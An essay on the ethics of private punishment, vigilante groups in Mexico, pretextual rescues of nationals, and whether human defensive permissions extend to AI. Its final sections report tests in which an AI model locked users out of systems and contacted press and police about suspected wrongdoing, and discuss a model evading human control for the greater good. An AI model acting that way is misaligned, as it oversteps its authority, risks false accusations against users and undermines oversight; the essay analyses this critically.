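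One difficulty is that ten strangers might each claim the right to lock up the same thief. Simmons's supporters can say that the thief forfeits only a fixed amount of liberty, which the first punisher uses up, but then somebody has to keep track of how much he has already been punished. Other critics think forfeiture does not settle who may punish. R. A. Duff holds that punishment is a way of calling people to account, and that the standing to do this for crimes belongs to the political community. Alon Harel objects that a private punisher makes the offender suffer on the judgment of a mere equal.

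These objections are convincing where there are courts. They are harder to accept if someone commits a murder on an island that belongs to no state, since they seem to imply that the other islanders may restrain him but never punish him.

### Judges in their own cause

Locke himself raised the most practical objection to letting individuals punish, that people favor themselves and their friends and that anger leads them to punish others too severely. He agreed that government is the proper remedy, but added that an absolute monarch also judges his own case, and is more dangerous because he commands many people.

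Even a modest bias can make reprisals escalate. Suppose two feuding families each honestly overestimate the harm they have suffered by 20 percent. If each repays what it thinks it suffered, an injury of 10 units leads to a reprisal of 12, then one of 14.4, and the fourth reprisal is more than twice as bad as the original injury.

Private punishers are also more likely than defenders to pick the wrong person, because a defender often sees the attack, while a punisher usually has to work out afterward who did it. A punisher who does this without a court's safeguards cannot plead that there was no time, as a defender often can.

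In *The Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that private enforcement would be wrong even among unbiased people. He thought everyone has a right not to be subject to another person's choice. Suppose two honest neighbors disagree about where their boundary runs, and one enforces her view. The other must then live by her judgment, although she has no more authority than he does. Kant concluded that only a public authority, acting for everyone under general laws, can enforce rights without subjecting some people to the private will of others, and that people therefore have a duty to leave the state of nature and set one up.

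Kant's argument is a stronger objection to private punishment than to defense. A person who stops a murder interferes with someone who is already attacking another person. But even when guilt is certain, reasonable people disagree about how many years in prison a robbery deserves, so a private punisher has to impose her own answer.

### When the state fails

If punishment gets its legitimacy from public authority, we need to know what people may do when the authorities are absent or corrupt. Locke says a man may kill a thief who attacks him to steal his horse or coat, but must appeal to the law against a thief who has already robbed him of everything. This restriction depends on the law working. If officials protect the violent by a "manifest perverting of justice", Locke thinks the state of war continues.

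Ferzan agrees that a state's failure may matter but denies that it turns punishment into self-defense. If Norman was entitled to take the state's place, she was also bound by the limits on what a state may do to an offender.

Bias and error are also still problems when the state fails, so people have a reason to create fair procedures of their own. Some communities in the Mexican state of Guerrero have done this. Trevizo (2024), in *Organizational Form and Fragmentation in the Lethal Outcomes of Mexico’s Vigilante Mobilizations*, describes a federation of indigenous community police called the CRAC. Village assemblies elect unpaid officers for a year or two and can expel those who misbehave. In 1998, state officials authorized the federation to detain, judge and punish offenders, or to reeducate them. Its officers are much closer to a public authority than a man with a grudge is, although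 they began without the government's permission.

### From protection agency to state

Robert Nozick tried to show in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how private enforcers could become a state without violating anyone's rights. He starts from Locke's state of nature, where people pay agencies to protect them and punish those who wrong them. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one agency usually loses, its clients move to the winner, because their own agency protects them poorly against the winner's clients. If the agencies agree on a common court instead, they in effect become one system. Either way, a single agency or federation comes to dominate the area.

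Some people still enforce their own rights, and the agency's clients fear that they will punish them by mistake. Nozick thinks people may forbid others to impose such risks on them. The agency therefore announces that it will punish anyone who uses an unreliable procedure against its clients. It claims no right that others lack. But only the agency is strong enough to enforce its judgments about which procedures are reliable, so it gains a near-monopoly on force.

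The ban disadvantages the independents, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate them is usually to protect them in disputes with the agency's clients. Suppose this protection costs $300 a year, and an independent used to spend $100 protecting himself. He contributes that $100, and if he cannot comfortably pay more, the agency covers the other $200. Once the agency protects everyone in the area, Nozick considers it a minimal state.

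Suppose an agency with a thousand guards and one with fifty each sincerely consider the other's courts unreliable. On Nozick's account, each may forbid the other to punish its clients, but only the larger can enforce the ban. If they exchanged guards, the smaller agency would become the near-state, even though neither agency's courts had changed. Superior strength determines whose judgment prevails, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to accept that judgment. The same would be true of a protective AI that came to dominate.

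Nozick has a better argument when he suggests that the right to punish may belong to everyone jointly. The dominant agency would then have the best claim to exercise that right, because most people have authorized it to act for them. This bases the agency's claim on consent rather than force, but the independents have not consented. Compensating them doesn't make the agency impartial, since it still judges their disputes with its own paying clients. Nozick shows at most that the agency is permitted to stop some people from punishing others.

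### The self-defense groups of Michoacán

Vigilantism is the organized use of private force, without legal authority, to keep order or punish wrongdoers. Trevizo notes that vigilantes, unlike guerrillas, do not seek to overthrow the state. Vigilantes often combine defense with punishment, as armed groups did in Michoacán, in western Mexico.

A cartel called the Knights Templar took control of much of Michoacán in 2011. It promised to protect people from extortion, then extorted nearly everyone. *Ten Years of Vigilantes* (Le Cour Grandmaison, 2023) reports that a couple of hundred armed men rose against it in February 2013. They called themselves *autodefensas*, or self-defense groups. By the spring of 2014 they numbered around 15,000, and by August 2015 they had broken the cartel with the help of federal forces.

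The groups' checkpoints were largely defensive, and the case for defense was strong because the cartel kidnapped and raped people and had corrupted many local officials. But the groups also hunted down suspected cartel members, took their property, drove out whole families and killed some people. Herrera (2021), in *The limits of resistance to criminal governance*, reports that the groups sometimes handed captured cartel members over to townspeople, who staged a trial and quite often pardoned them. Human rights investigators found that in other cases vigilantes ransacked homes and pointed guns at the people inside.

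Trevizo used news reports to count deaths connected with vigilante groups from 2013 to 2015. She found at least 84 in Michoacán and 26 in Guerrero, although about 20,000 people had mobilized in each state. The totals include people the cartels killed, such as 16 who died when the Knights Templar ambushed a demonstration.

She attributes much of the difference to how the groups were organized. In Michoacán, businessmen paid for weapons and some of the fighters, and outsiders set up most of the local groups. In Guerrero, most groups answered to village assemblies and stayed on the defensive. None of the deaths she counted involved the CRAC. Of Guerrero's 26 deaths, 20 occurred in shoot-outs involving a splinter group that did not routinely elect its forces. Two states are too few to prove her explanation, especially since Guerrero had eleven cartels and Michoacán one, but the contrast within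 Guerrero supports the view that accountability restrains armed groups.

It is harder to tell whether the groups reduced crime. Sierra (2026), in *Michoacán, 20 años de la guerra contra el narco*, gives the state prosecutor's figures:

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide investigations | 755 | 902 | 897 |
| Kidnapping reports | 135 | 202 | 89 |
| Extortion reports | 342 | 261 | 204 |

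Sierra warns that these records cannot show that the groups caused the declines. Federal forces were fighting the cartel at the same time, and frightened victims may not report extortion.

Del Rio (2023), in *Do Vigilante Groups Reduce Cartel-Related Violence?*, found a similar pattern in the areas where the groups operated. Homicides rose at first, while kidnapping and extortion fell. After the government removed the groups, homicides and kidnappings increased, which Del Rio blames on a power vacuum. Herrera found that violence grew between 2015 and 2020 in the municipalities where groups had formed, but puts more blame on the government's decision to absorb them, which empowered new criminals. Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers who studied Mexico as a whole were more favorable, concluding that community-led groups reduced many kinds of crime.

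The government began absorbing the groups in May 2014, when it enrolled some of their members in a new Rural Force. "We are the government now!" one leader announced on television. Another leader, José Manuel Mireles, rejected the deal and spent more than three years in prison without a trial. Le Cour Grandmaison argues that the government chose its partners for their usefulness as allies, not for having obeyed the law. Leaders filled the new force with their own followers, who kept their weapons when the force disbanded in 2015.

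Many of these leaders became local strongmen. Juan José Farías, who helped found and finance the groups, later led part of the United Cartels, a coalition of former vigilantes and criminals. From 2019 to 2022, it fought the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, which had helped fund the 2013 uprising. The United States sanctioned Farías and the coalition in August 2025 over terrorism, drug trafficking and extortion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Sanctions are not a conviction, but Sierra also traces several of the state's current criminal groups to the movement.

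In June 2026, Milenio's *Michoacán rechaza autodefensas armadas fuera de la ley* reported that Michoacán's government said it would support only communal guards it had certified. Certification will help only if officials check how the guards behave. A cartel boss in Guerrero told Le Cour Grandmaison that he had persuaded a village assembly to vote for a community police force and sign its register so his hitmen could run checkpoints without trouble from the army.

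## How is protection of nationals and kin used as a pretext for conquest?

A government that wants to pass off a conquest as a rescue usually claims to be protecting its own citizens in another country, or people there who share its language, religion or ancestry. Such people do sometimes need rescuing, so other governments cannot simply dismiss the claim.

### The legal claim

In 1952, the British jurist Humphrey Waldock set out the usual conditions for protecting nationals abroad by force. The nationals must face an imminent threat of injury, the local government must be failing or unable to protect them, and the rescuers must do no more than protect them. The last condition rules out annexation, since rescuers can bring people home without taking territory.

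Lawyers disagree about whether even a rescue that meets these conditions is legal. The UN Charter forbids force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of another state, and some lawyers used to argue that a rescue attacks neither. Just Security's *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* treats this as an old controversy that now matters much less. Another argument is that an attack on a state's citizens is an attack on the state, which would make the rescue self-defense under Article 51. Raby's *The Right of Intervention for the Protection of Nationals* (1989) describes a continuing dispute between the many people who considered such interventions unlawful and others who thought states had an independent right to carry them out.

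Nationality matters less morally than this debate suggests. A hijacker is liable to defensive force whatever the hostage's nationality, and on Thomson's view anyone may use that force. Citizenship gives the hostage's own government a special duty to take risks for the hostage, but it doesn't give that government any claim to the land where its citizens live.

### Entebbe

On June 27, 1976, Palestinian and German hijackers seized an Air France plane that had left Tel Aviv. They took it to Entebbe in Uganda, whose ruler, Idi Amin, supported them. They released most of the passengers but kept the Israelis, some other Jews and the crew, and threatened to kill them unless several governments freed about fifty prisoners. On the night of July 3, Israeli commandos landed at the airport, freed 102 hostages and left after about an hour and a half. Three hostages died in the raid, along with an Israeli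 officer, the hijackers and at least 20 Ugandan soldiers. Amin's men later murdered a fourth hostage, who had been in a hospital in Kampala.

The raid comes close to meeting Waldock's conditions. The hijackers had announced a deadline, so nobody had to take Israel's word for the danger, and the local government was helping the hijackers. Nobody could ask the hostages whether they wanted such a risky rescue, but it was reasonable to presume that they did.

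It is less clear that the raid was necessary, because Israel could have traded prisoners for the hostages, though this might have encouraged more hijackings. The commandos also destroyed Ugandan fighter planes on the ground, which was part of the rescue only if the planes might otherwise have chased them. The Security Council debated the raid but passed no resolution condemning or approving it.

### Four claims that ended in lost territory

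| | People to be protected | Who asked for help | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudetenland, 1938 | About three million German speakers, mostly Czechoslovak citizens | The main Sudeten German party, which took instructions from Hitler | Germany annexed the border regions, then occupied the rest of the Czech lands |
| Georgia, 2008 | Residents of South Ossetia with Russian passports, and Russian peacekeepers | Separatist authorities | Russia recognized South Ossetia and Abkhazia as states and kept troops in both |
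| Crimea, 2014 | Russian citizens, Russian speakers and Russian troops | A regional leader who took office after armed men seized the parliament, and Ukraine's ousted president | Russia annexed Crimea |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Residents of the Donbas, many with new Russian passports | Separatist leaders whom Russia supported | Russia claimed four more regions |

Many Sudeten Germans had real grievances, and by 1938 most of them supported Konrad Henlein's party. But that March, Hitler told Henlein to keep making demands that the Czechoslovak government could not accept, and in May he told his generals that he intended to destroy the country. Goodman (2006) notes in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* that Hitler won support at home by accusing foreign governments of denying self-determination to German nationals. In March 1939 his troops occupied Prague, where most people were Czech,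 and protecting Germans could no longer explain his actions.

The danger in Georgia was more serious. Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the main town of South Ossetia, on the night of August 7, 2008. An inquiry for the European Union later found the shelling unjustified. It accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers if they were attacked, but concluded that the wider Russian campaign went far beyond reasonable defense. Russian officials had spoken of genocide and about 2,000 dead, but Russian investigators eventually counted 162 civilian deaths.

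There was much less evidence of danger in Crimea. UN human rights monitors reported some attacks on ethnic Russians but found them neither systematic nor widespread. President Vladimir Putin cited threats to Russian citizens when he asked for authority to use force on March 1, 2014. A year later, he said he had already told his security chiefs on the morning of February 23 to start work on returning Crimea to Russia.

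In 2022, Putin said that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas. People had suffered there, but UN monitors had recorded 25 civilian deaths from the conflict in 2021, compared with more than 2,000 in 2014. The International Court of Justice said in March 2022 that it had no evidence of the alleged genocide and ordered Russia to suspend its operation. By then, Russian troops had advanced on Kyiv, hundreds of miles from the people Russia claimed to be protecting.

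In all four cases, the people who asked for help depended on the state that provided it. Some residents did want the intervention, and one willing victim may be enough to justify a rescue that harms no bystanders. But asking for protection is different from asking for annexation, and those who want protection cannot consent to annexation on behalf of their neighbors. Russia's allies organized Crimea's referendum while Russian troops controlled the peninsula, and the ballot had no option to leave things as they were.

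### Issuing passports first

A government may give citizenship to people in another country so that it can later claim to be protecting its nationals there. After Russia changed its citizenship law in 2002, it gave passports to residents of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, and by 2008 most people in both regions had one. The EU inquiry found that granting citizenship on this scale without Georgia's consent was unlawful, and that most of the recipients were not Russian nationals under international law. In 2019, Russia introduced a fast citizenship procedure for residents of the separatist parts of the Donbas, and more than 700,000 people had used it before the 2022 invasion.

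Many recipients had good reasons to accept a Russian passport, which could bring a pension or the chance to travel. But having one did not change whether anyone was attacking them, so it did not affect whether there was a case for defending them.

Russia has continued to press people to take its citizenship after occupying their land. In March 2025, Putin ordered Ukrainians without legal status in Russia to obtain it or leave by September 10. Because Russia applies its laws to the occupied regions, the order put residents without Russian passports at risk of losing their homes. Russia can later claim to be protecting those who give in and become citizens.

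Israel used kinship to justify bombing Syrian government forces and the defense ministry in Damascus in July 2025. It said it was protecting the Druze, a religious minority with members in both countries. Human rights investigators documented that government forces executed Druze civilians, so the danger was real. One prominent Druze leader had appealed for outside help, but others rejected Israeli intervention. Israel also wanted to keep the Syrian army out of the south, where it had seized territory in December 2024. Its motives were probably mixed, but that doesn't settle whether the strikes were justified.

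The American appeal to the safety of its own forces in the 2026 war on Iran was a narrower claim of the same kind.

### Telling a rescue from a pretext

A government's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives. DAWN points out that a state acting for humanitarian reasons may prefer to claim self-defense, because the law is more likely to accept it. The American invasion of Grenada in 1983 may have had good humanitarian effects, but the United States expressly declined to rely on a right of humanitarian intervention.

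A government's conduct is better evidence of its motives than its claim to be rescuing people. A rescuer needs enough force to reach the people in danger and enough time to make them safe. Suppose half of all governments that claim to be rescuing people are sincere, and that 90 percent of the sincere ones leave within a month, compared with 20 percent of the insincere ones. If a government is still there after a month, the chance that it was sincere falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

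This evidence is available only after troops have entered. Before then, other governments can ask whether independent observers have confirmed the danger, whether the victims have freely asked for help, and whether the planned force fits the task. They can also offer another solution, such as monitors or safe passage out. A sincere rescuer should welcome an offer that would protect the victims equally well, but a government that wants the territory has a reason to refuse it.

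A sincere defender can fail several of these tests. It may believe false reports, as Homeowner does when she takes the innocent twin for a murderer, or presume consent from people who would rather it stayed away. It may stay too long because it fears that the attackers will return, or expand its mission as NATO did in Libya. These failures can make an intervention wrong without showing that the rescue was a pretext. Annexation is much harder to explain as an honest mistake, since a defender who fears for people's safety can guard them without ruling them permanently.

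A bad motive does not always make a rescue wrong. If a selfish government stops a massacre, uses no more force than necessary and then leaves, the victims have little reason to wish it had stayed away. But a government with something to gain is less likely to limit itself to what is necessary.

### Provoking an attack in order to answer it

Hitler's instructions to Henlein suggest another kind of pretext, in which a government provokes the danger it then offers to remove. Individuals do this too. In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan (2013) discusses the film *Death Wish*, whose hero poses as an easy victim so that he can kill the muggers who attack him. She argues that he isn't justified, because he acts as a vigilante and usurps the state's role.

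She also considers a judge's example in which a white supremacist shouts racial insults at mourners during the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. They rush at him, and he shoots several of them. The mourners act wrongly, since insults don't make a person liable to violence, but it seems wrong for him to shoot them too. The problem is to explain how he can keep his right not to be attacked and yet lose his right to fight back.

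Ferzan says that a provoker loses his right to self-defense because he knowingly and unjustifiably created the risk of attack. He loses only the right to resist the kind of attack he foresaw. If he expected a punch and someone draws a knife, he may still defend himself against the knife. The provocation must be unjustified, because otherwise a bully could take away a woman's right to self-defense just by threatening to attack her if she left her house.

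According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa Hecht objects that this treats provocateurs worse than ordinary attackers. Someone who throws a punch may defend himself if his victim responds with lethal force, because that response is disproportionate, but someone who merely insults a man, expecting him to respond with lethal force, may not, even though throwing a punch is usually worse than an insult. Hecht holds that a provocateur forfeits rights in proportion to his contribution to the unjust threat. On her view, the man at the funeral may protect himself, but not by killing anyone.

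Jonas Haeg thinks a provoker's right to defend himself depends partly on whether the provocation undermines the other person's self-control. If it does, and the provoker could reasonably have foreseen this, he acquires a duty to protect the person he provoked. This duty weakens his right to defend himself because it gives him a reason to accept some harm rather than injure someone he has driven into a rage. On Haeg's account, the provoker's right isn't weakened in this way if he tempts an enemy who stays in full control, even if he wanted the fight.

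Haeg's account is hard to apply to governments, which usually plan their attacks. Ferzan's and Hecht's accounts are easier to extend. A government that deliberately provokes a neighbor into attacking its troops would lose some or all of its right to defend those troops. But the attack may fall on civilians who provoked nobody and so keep all their rights. In another of Ferzan's cases, based on Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago provokes Othello into trying to kill Desdemona. Iago must try to save her because he caused the danger.

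If Russia deliberately provoked Georgia in 2008, which is disputed, it could still have had a duty to protect the people of Tskhinvali. But it would have had a stronger reason than an innocent rescuer to bear the burden itself, for example by risking its own soldiers to evacuate civilians instead of bombing Georgian towns. Russia's duty would have been to repair harm it had caused, which is a poor basis for acquiring territory.

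### Would legalizing intervention make pretexts worse?

Some lawyers want to legalize humanitarian intervention without Security Council approval, which would let states use force to protect another state's citizens from atrocities, not just to rescue their own nationals. The usual objection is that aggressors would exploit such a rule. Hugo Grotius answered a version of this objection in 1625, writing that "Pirates, also, sail the sea" and that a right does not disappear because evil people abuse it. Emer de Vattel replied in the next century that Grotius had given ambitious rulers countless pretexts. Most governments still share Vattel's worry. Goodman counts more than 133 states, with about 80 percent of the world's people, that rejected legalization in the five years before he wrote.

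Goodman argues that legalizing humanitarian intervention could discourage wars with ulterior motives. Leaders who justify a confrontation in humanitarian terms build political support around those terms, which affects what they can do next. He draws on studies of international disputes from 1816 to 1992. Among disputes between major and minor powers, about 48 percent of those over territory escalated to war, compared with 12 percent of those over a country's government. If legalization led aggressive states to make humanitarian demands instead of territorial ones, fewer of their disputes might end in war.

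If the new rule had this effect on ten disputes, and they then led to war as often as other disputes over a country's government, the expected number of wars would fall from 4.8 to 1.2. But if the rule also encouraged 30 more disputes of that kind, they would produce about 3.7 wars and cancel the gain.

It is also doubtful that changing the stated reason for a dispute would change how it develops. Territorial disputes may escalate because governments care so much about territory, and a government that wants land will still want it after giving a humanitarian reason. Goodman acknowledges that the studies were not designed to test his theory and that his inferences are speculative. The studies had no separate category for humanitarian interventions, so he uses disputes over governments as the nearest substitute. He also recognizes that the effects may differ between democracies and dictatorships,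 which matters because Hitler faced little domestic restraint.

Public justifications can also commit leaders to fighting. One of Goodman's historical examples is the British prime minister Lord Palmerston, who urged his negotiators not to make concessions because the public was watching. His rhetoric limited his choices and made compromise harder.

Goodman's argument seems weakest for claims about kin. A target government can answer a complaint about persecution by ending the persecution and admitting observers, which leaves an insincere accuser with less to complain about, but it can meet a demand to reunite people with their homeland only by giving up land. A rule that allowed force to stop atrocities but gave no extra weight to shared nationality or ancestry would be harder for an insincere accuser to exploit.

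The legal scholar Oscar Schachter preferred to keep intervention illegal and pardon it when the need was evident and the humanitarian intention clear. This gives a sincere rescuer some hope of leniency without giving an aggressor a legal argument in advance. But to intervene, conscientious governments must break the law and rely on others to forgive them. Koh, in *Humanitarian Intervention*, questions whether this arrangement can last when states regularly intervene without formal legal justification. He was writing after the United States fired missiles at Syria in April 2017 without UN Security Council approval.

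## Do the permissions of human defenders extend to an AI?

Every defender so far has been a person or a group of people, and theories of defense assume this. They explain who may use force by appealing to rights and to other people's duties not to violate them. The philosopher Linda Eggert points out that an AI system might decide whom to harm without having any duties. She calls this problem Agency Without Duties.

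Eggert wrote about the narrow systems of her time, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which each do one kind of task. She argues that they have no duties because they lack the understanding and self-control of a responsible agent. If violating a right means breaching a duty, it is unclear how a car that kills a pedestrian could violate the pedestrian's rights. Often the designers or operators have violated those rights. But a system might act so independently that we cannot trace the death to anyone's breach of duty.

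One of the three responses Eggert considers is to treat the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike. She rejects this because the pedestrian had a right not to be killed, and killing someone who has that right should have consequences, such as a claim to compensation. Also, unlike lightning, an AI is built and deployed by people for a purpose.

Thomson's causal account is another possible solution, because it allows rights violations without fault or agency. The pedestrian would then have a claim to compensation. But McMahan objects that a boulder cannot be subject to moral constraints. Eggert thinks we would need a new category of agent, one that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfill them, and she doubts that this makes sense.

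Designers could also make a system act as if it had duties. Eggert compares this to a person in a closed room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The answers might all be correct, but she thinks a moral agent must also notice what matters morally in a situation, reason about unfamiliar conflicts, and care about getting the answer right. She calls this moral receptiveness, and argues that people owe it to each other to entrust moral decisions only to agents who have it.

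Her description fits a self-driving car better than a current language model, which can discuss moral cases that nobody prepared it for. Its output suggests that it can notice moral considerations and reason about them, but no output can prove that it cares about them. Caring is probably not necessary anyway. A mercenary who rescues hostages only for the money may still act permissibly, and the hostage-takers cannot complain about his motives.

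Agency Without Duties is also less relevant to some questions than to others. Whether people may deploy a protective AI depends on their own duties, which are not in doubt. Whether the AI may go beyond its instructions depends largely on how good its judgment is and who authorized it to use that judgment. Even an AI with perfect judgment might lack some permissions that humans have, because it has no life of its own to protect.

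### Defending others with no life at stake

Eggert thinks AI systems should not always follow the principles that apply to people. Soldiers who kill innocent people often have an excuse, such as fear or bad information, and a robot has none, so she concludes that the rules for robots must be stricter. This argument is weak because an excuse reduces blame for a wrong act without making the act permissible. The same rule could therefore apply to both soldiers and robots. She also argues that cars and weapons need different principles, because a car should minimize harm while a weapon should hit only people who are liable to be harmed. But a single principle could explain both, since people crossing a road are rarely liable to be harmed.

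Her argument about partiality is better. A government has to value all its citizens equally, so it might have to forbid a car from favoring its passengers in ways that would be permissible for the passengers themselves.

The same issue arises if a machine guards the well in Nozick's case. If Victim may vaporize Falling Person only because he has a prerogative to favor his own life, that permission does not extend to the machine in its own right. One could reply that the machine belongs to Victim and only does for him what he could do with his ray gun. This reply is plausible if he switched the machine on knowing what it would do, but less so if one company runs the same system to protect everyone, including Falling Person.

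Losing the prerogative matters in more ordinary cases too. In the earlier doorbell example, asking the visitor who he was cut the chance of killing an innocent man from 10 percent to 5. Suppose that asking adds four percentage points to Homeowner's risk of death. If she may count her life double, those four points count as eight, which outweighs the five-point reduction in the visitor's risk, so she may shoot without asking. A guard robot that gives both lives equal weight must ask first, because four points is less than five. Danger to the robot hardly counts, unless losing it would leave Homeowner undefended.

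A machine would also have fewer reasons to stand aside. People may refuse a rescue that would probably kill them, and some philosophers think Engineer may refuse to turn the trolley because killing someone is a terrible burden. Neither reason applies to a machine with no interests of its own. If such a machine had duties, it would be less free than a person both to use force and to do nothing.

Resisting an AI defender would also be easier to justify. An innocent visitor may smash a robot that is about to shoot him without asking whether it is liable, because it has no right not to be smashed. In Defensive Trolley, McMahan allows Workman to jam the switch if this does not harm Engineer. If Engineer is a robot, McMahan would presumably let Workman break it as well. Frowe would still object, since the five would die.

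Eggert raises another puzzle, which she calls Perverting Permissibility. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from hitting five others. Suppose this is wrong because of what pushing involves for the person who does it, not because of what it does to the man. If a robot pushes him, that reason disappears and the act seems to become permissible. Eggert suggests focusing on the victim's rights instead, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians. That seems right, since the man has the same complaint whoever pushes him. He also has a complaint against whoever put the robot there knowing what it would do.

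### A gun that decides when to fire

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) made an early proposal for a protective machine, a gun with built-in ethical reasoning that locks when someone tries to use it wrongly. They imagine how this could have changed the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The attacker's rifle locks in the parking lot, and the AI has already alerted the police. If he draws a knife instead, the officers can shoot him, because the AI in their guns judges that permissible.

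They tested the idea in two simple simulations on a laptop. In one, the program reasoned from a rule against depriving an innocent person of the chance to pursue any future goals, and proved in less than a second that the attacker's gun had to lock. In the other, killing the attacker would save four law enforcement officers, and the program took three seconds to prove that the gun aimed at him should not lock.

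The program used a version of the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about acts with both good and bad results, for the second proof. The act must not be forbidden in itself, and it must do more good than harm by a set margin. The agent must intend only the good results, must not use the harm as a means to them, and must wish that the act were unnecessary.

The doctrine is a poor substitute for a theory of liability. In Murder, one person dies either way. If both deaths count equally, killing Attacker does no net good, so the act fails the test and Victim's gun should lock. The program could avoid this by giving Attacker's death less weight, but that would require identifying who is responsible for the threat, and the doctrine provides no way to do so.

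The program found its proofs quickly because its designers had already specified who was innocent and what the attacker intended, which are hard to determine in a real parking lot. Bringsjord and colleagues recognize that a guarding AI would have to determine what the person holding the gun intends, but they don't explain how it would do so. Their first simulation also keeps the gun locked unless the program can prove an exception. This protects people from murderers, but someone who needs the gun for self-defense could die because the program lacks the evidence to prove it.

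Locking a gun is one of the mildest ways to stop an attacker. If the program is right that he is about to attack, the lock only stops him from doing something he had no right to do. Locking the gun is easier to justify on weak evidence than shooting him, provided he does not need the gun to protect himself.

The proposal becomes much more intrusive in its replies to objections. One objection is that criminals will use guns with no AI in them, as the terrorists who attacked the Paris newspaper *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 did. The reply is that AI systems connected to sensors across a city could spot armed men on their way to an attack and stop them. But such a system would have to watch everyone and judge their intentions before anyone raised a weapon. If attackers are very rare, even an accurate system would mostly stop harmless people.

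They also want the AI to follow ethics even where local law departs widely from standard Western ethical theories. Someone then has to choose which ethics it follows, and Kant's objection to private enforcement applies because everyone in the city would have to live by the judgment of whoever programmed the system.

A city that installed such a system would at least be an identifiable body that could pay compensation for the system's mistakes. Eggert notes that compensation does not require anyone to be morally to blame, and that users might accept responsibility for harm in advance. She thinks it is better for people to be answerable for harm, but perverse to prefer more deaths just to have someone to hold responsible.

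### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a few things that the company's AI model, Claude, must never do, whatever anyone tells it. These "hard constraints" limit Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraint does not require it to stop other people from carrying one out.

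Claude must not undermine human oversight, even to prevent a much worse attack by someone else. A human in that position might have a lesser-evil justification for breaking the rule. Anthropic accepts that the rule could sometimes have terrible results. It explains separately that it uses a few fixed rules because they make a model easier to predict and test, although they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

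Rules of this kind also make a model harder to manipulate. If a model would break a rule whenever it believed this would prevent a catastrophe, anyone could get it to break the rule by convincing it that a catastrophe was coming. Human rescuers can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has tried everything else. For now, the company wants Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could be very harmful. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it, so a model built for defense might have different rules.

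OpenAI relies more on a chain of command, in which its own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. The October 2025 version of these rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), told models not to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Models could consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting their rules, but could not act on that aim directly unless someone told them to. A user also could not change how a model applied its rules by arguing that thousands of people would otherwise die.

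If two of the highest rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing. That fits the common view that Engineer need not turn the trolley, but not Frowe's view that she must. However, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm after its automated monitoring flagged the case and a person reviewed it. It therefore left the decision to intervene to people, and used a test much like the legal requirement of imminence.

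OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five main values is minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions, which is much narrower than a duty to prevent harm by others.

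*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. A model should warn people when it thinks they are making a mistake, but should not replace their judgment with its own. It must support human efforts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and it may not get around a restriction by delegating the task. In a change that could matter for defense, users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

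Both companies therefore forbid their models to do much that Thomson would allow a human stranger to do. OpenAI has argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Kant had a similar worry about private enforcement. A passer-by who tackles a mugger imposes her judgment on one man, whereas a company that trained a model to fight injustice would impose its judgment wherever people used the model.

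Critics disagree about which company's approach is safer. A model with strong values might conclude that it should evade human control for the greater good, while one that mainly follows orders has less reason to do so. But an obedient model behaves only as well as the people instructing it, except when it has to refuse a request.

### When models intervened unasked

In tests, models have sometimes gone further than these rules allow. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes scenarios in which the model had access to a computer's command line, had been told to take initiative, and found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems or sending evidence to the press and the police. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* adds that the model also reported suspected misconduct to regulators, and that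 this happened only in testing.

In a passage quoted in Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, Anthropic called such intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that the model could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. This is the problem of the mistaken defender again. A homeowner can look through the window or call a neighbor, but an AI agent may see only the files that someone has chosen to give it, so it may often be unable to fulfill any duty to investigate before acting.

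Scale makes such mistakes more serious. Suppose agents handle a million business tasks, 100 of which involve serious fraud. If they detect 90 of the frauds and wrongly suspect fraud in one in 200 honest tasks, they will make about 5,000 false accusations. An accountant who used the same standard might make only a few in her career. Reporting each suspicion to the user or the company's compliance office would do far less damage than reporting it to the police.

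SnitchBench, which tests whether models report wrongdoing, makes a similar distinction. According to Simon Willison, a second AI model searches the logs for attempts to contact government agencies or the media. Emails to a company's own compliance staff and warnings to the user do not count. The test measures the most drastic kind of reporting, but it can miss other ways of getting information out.

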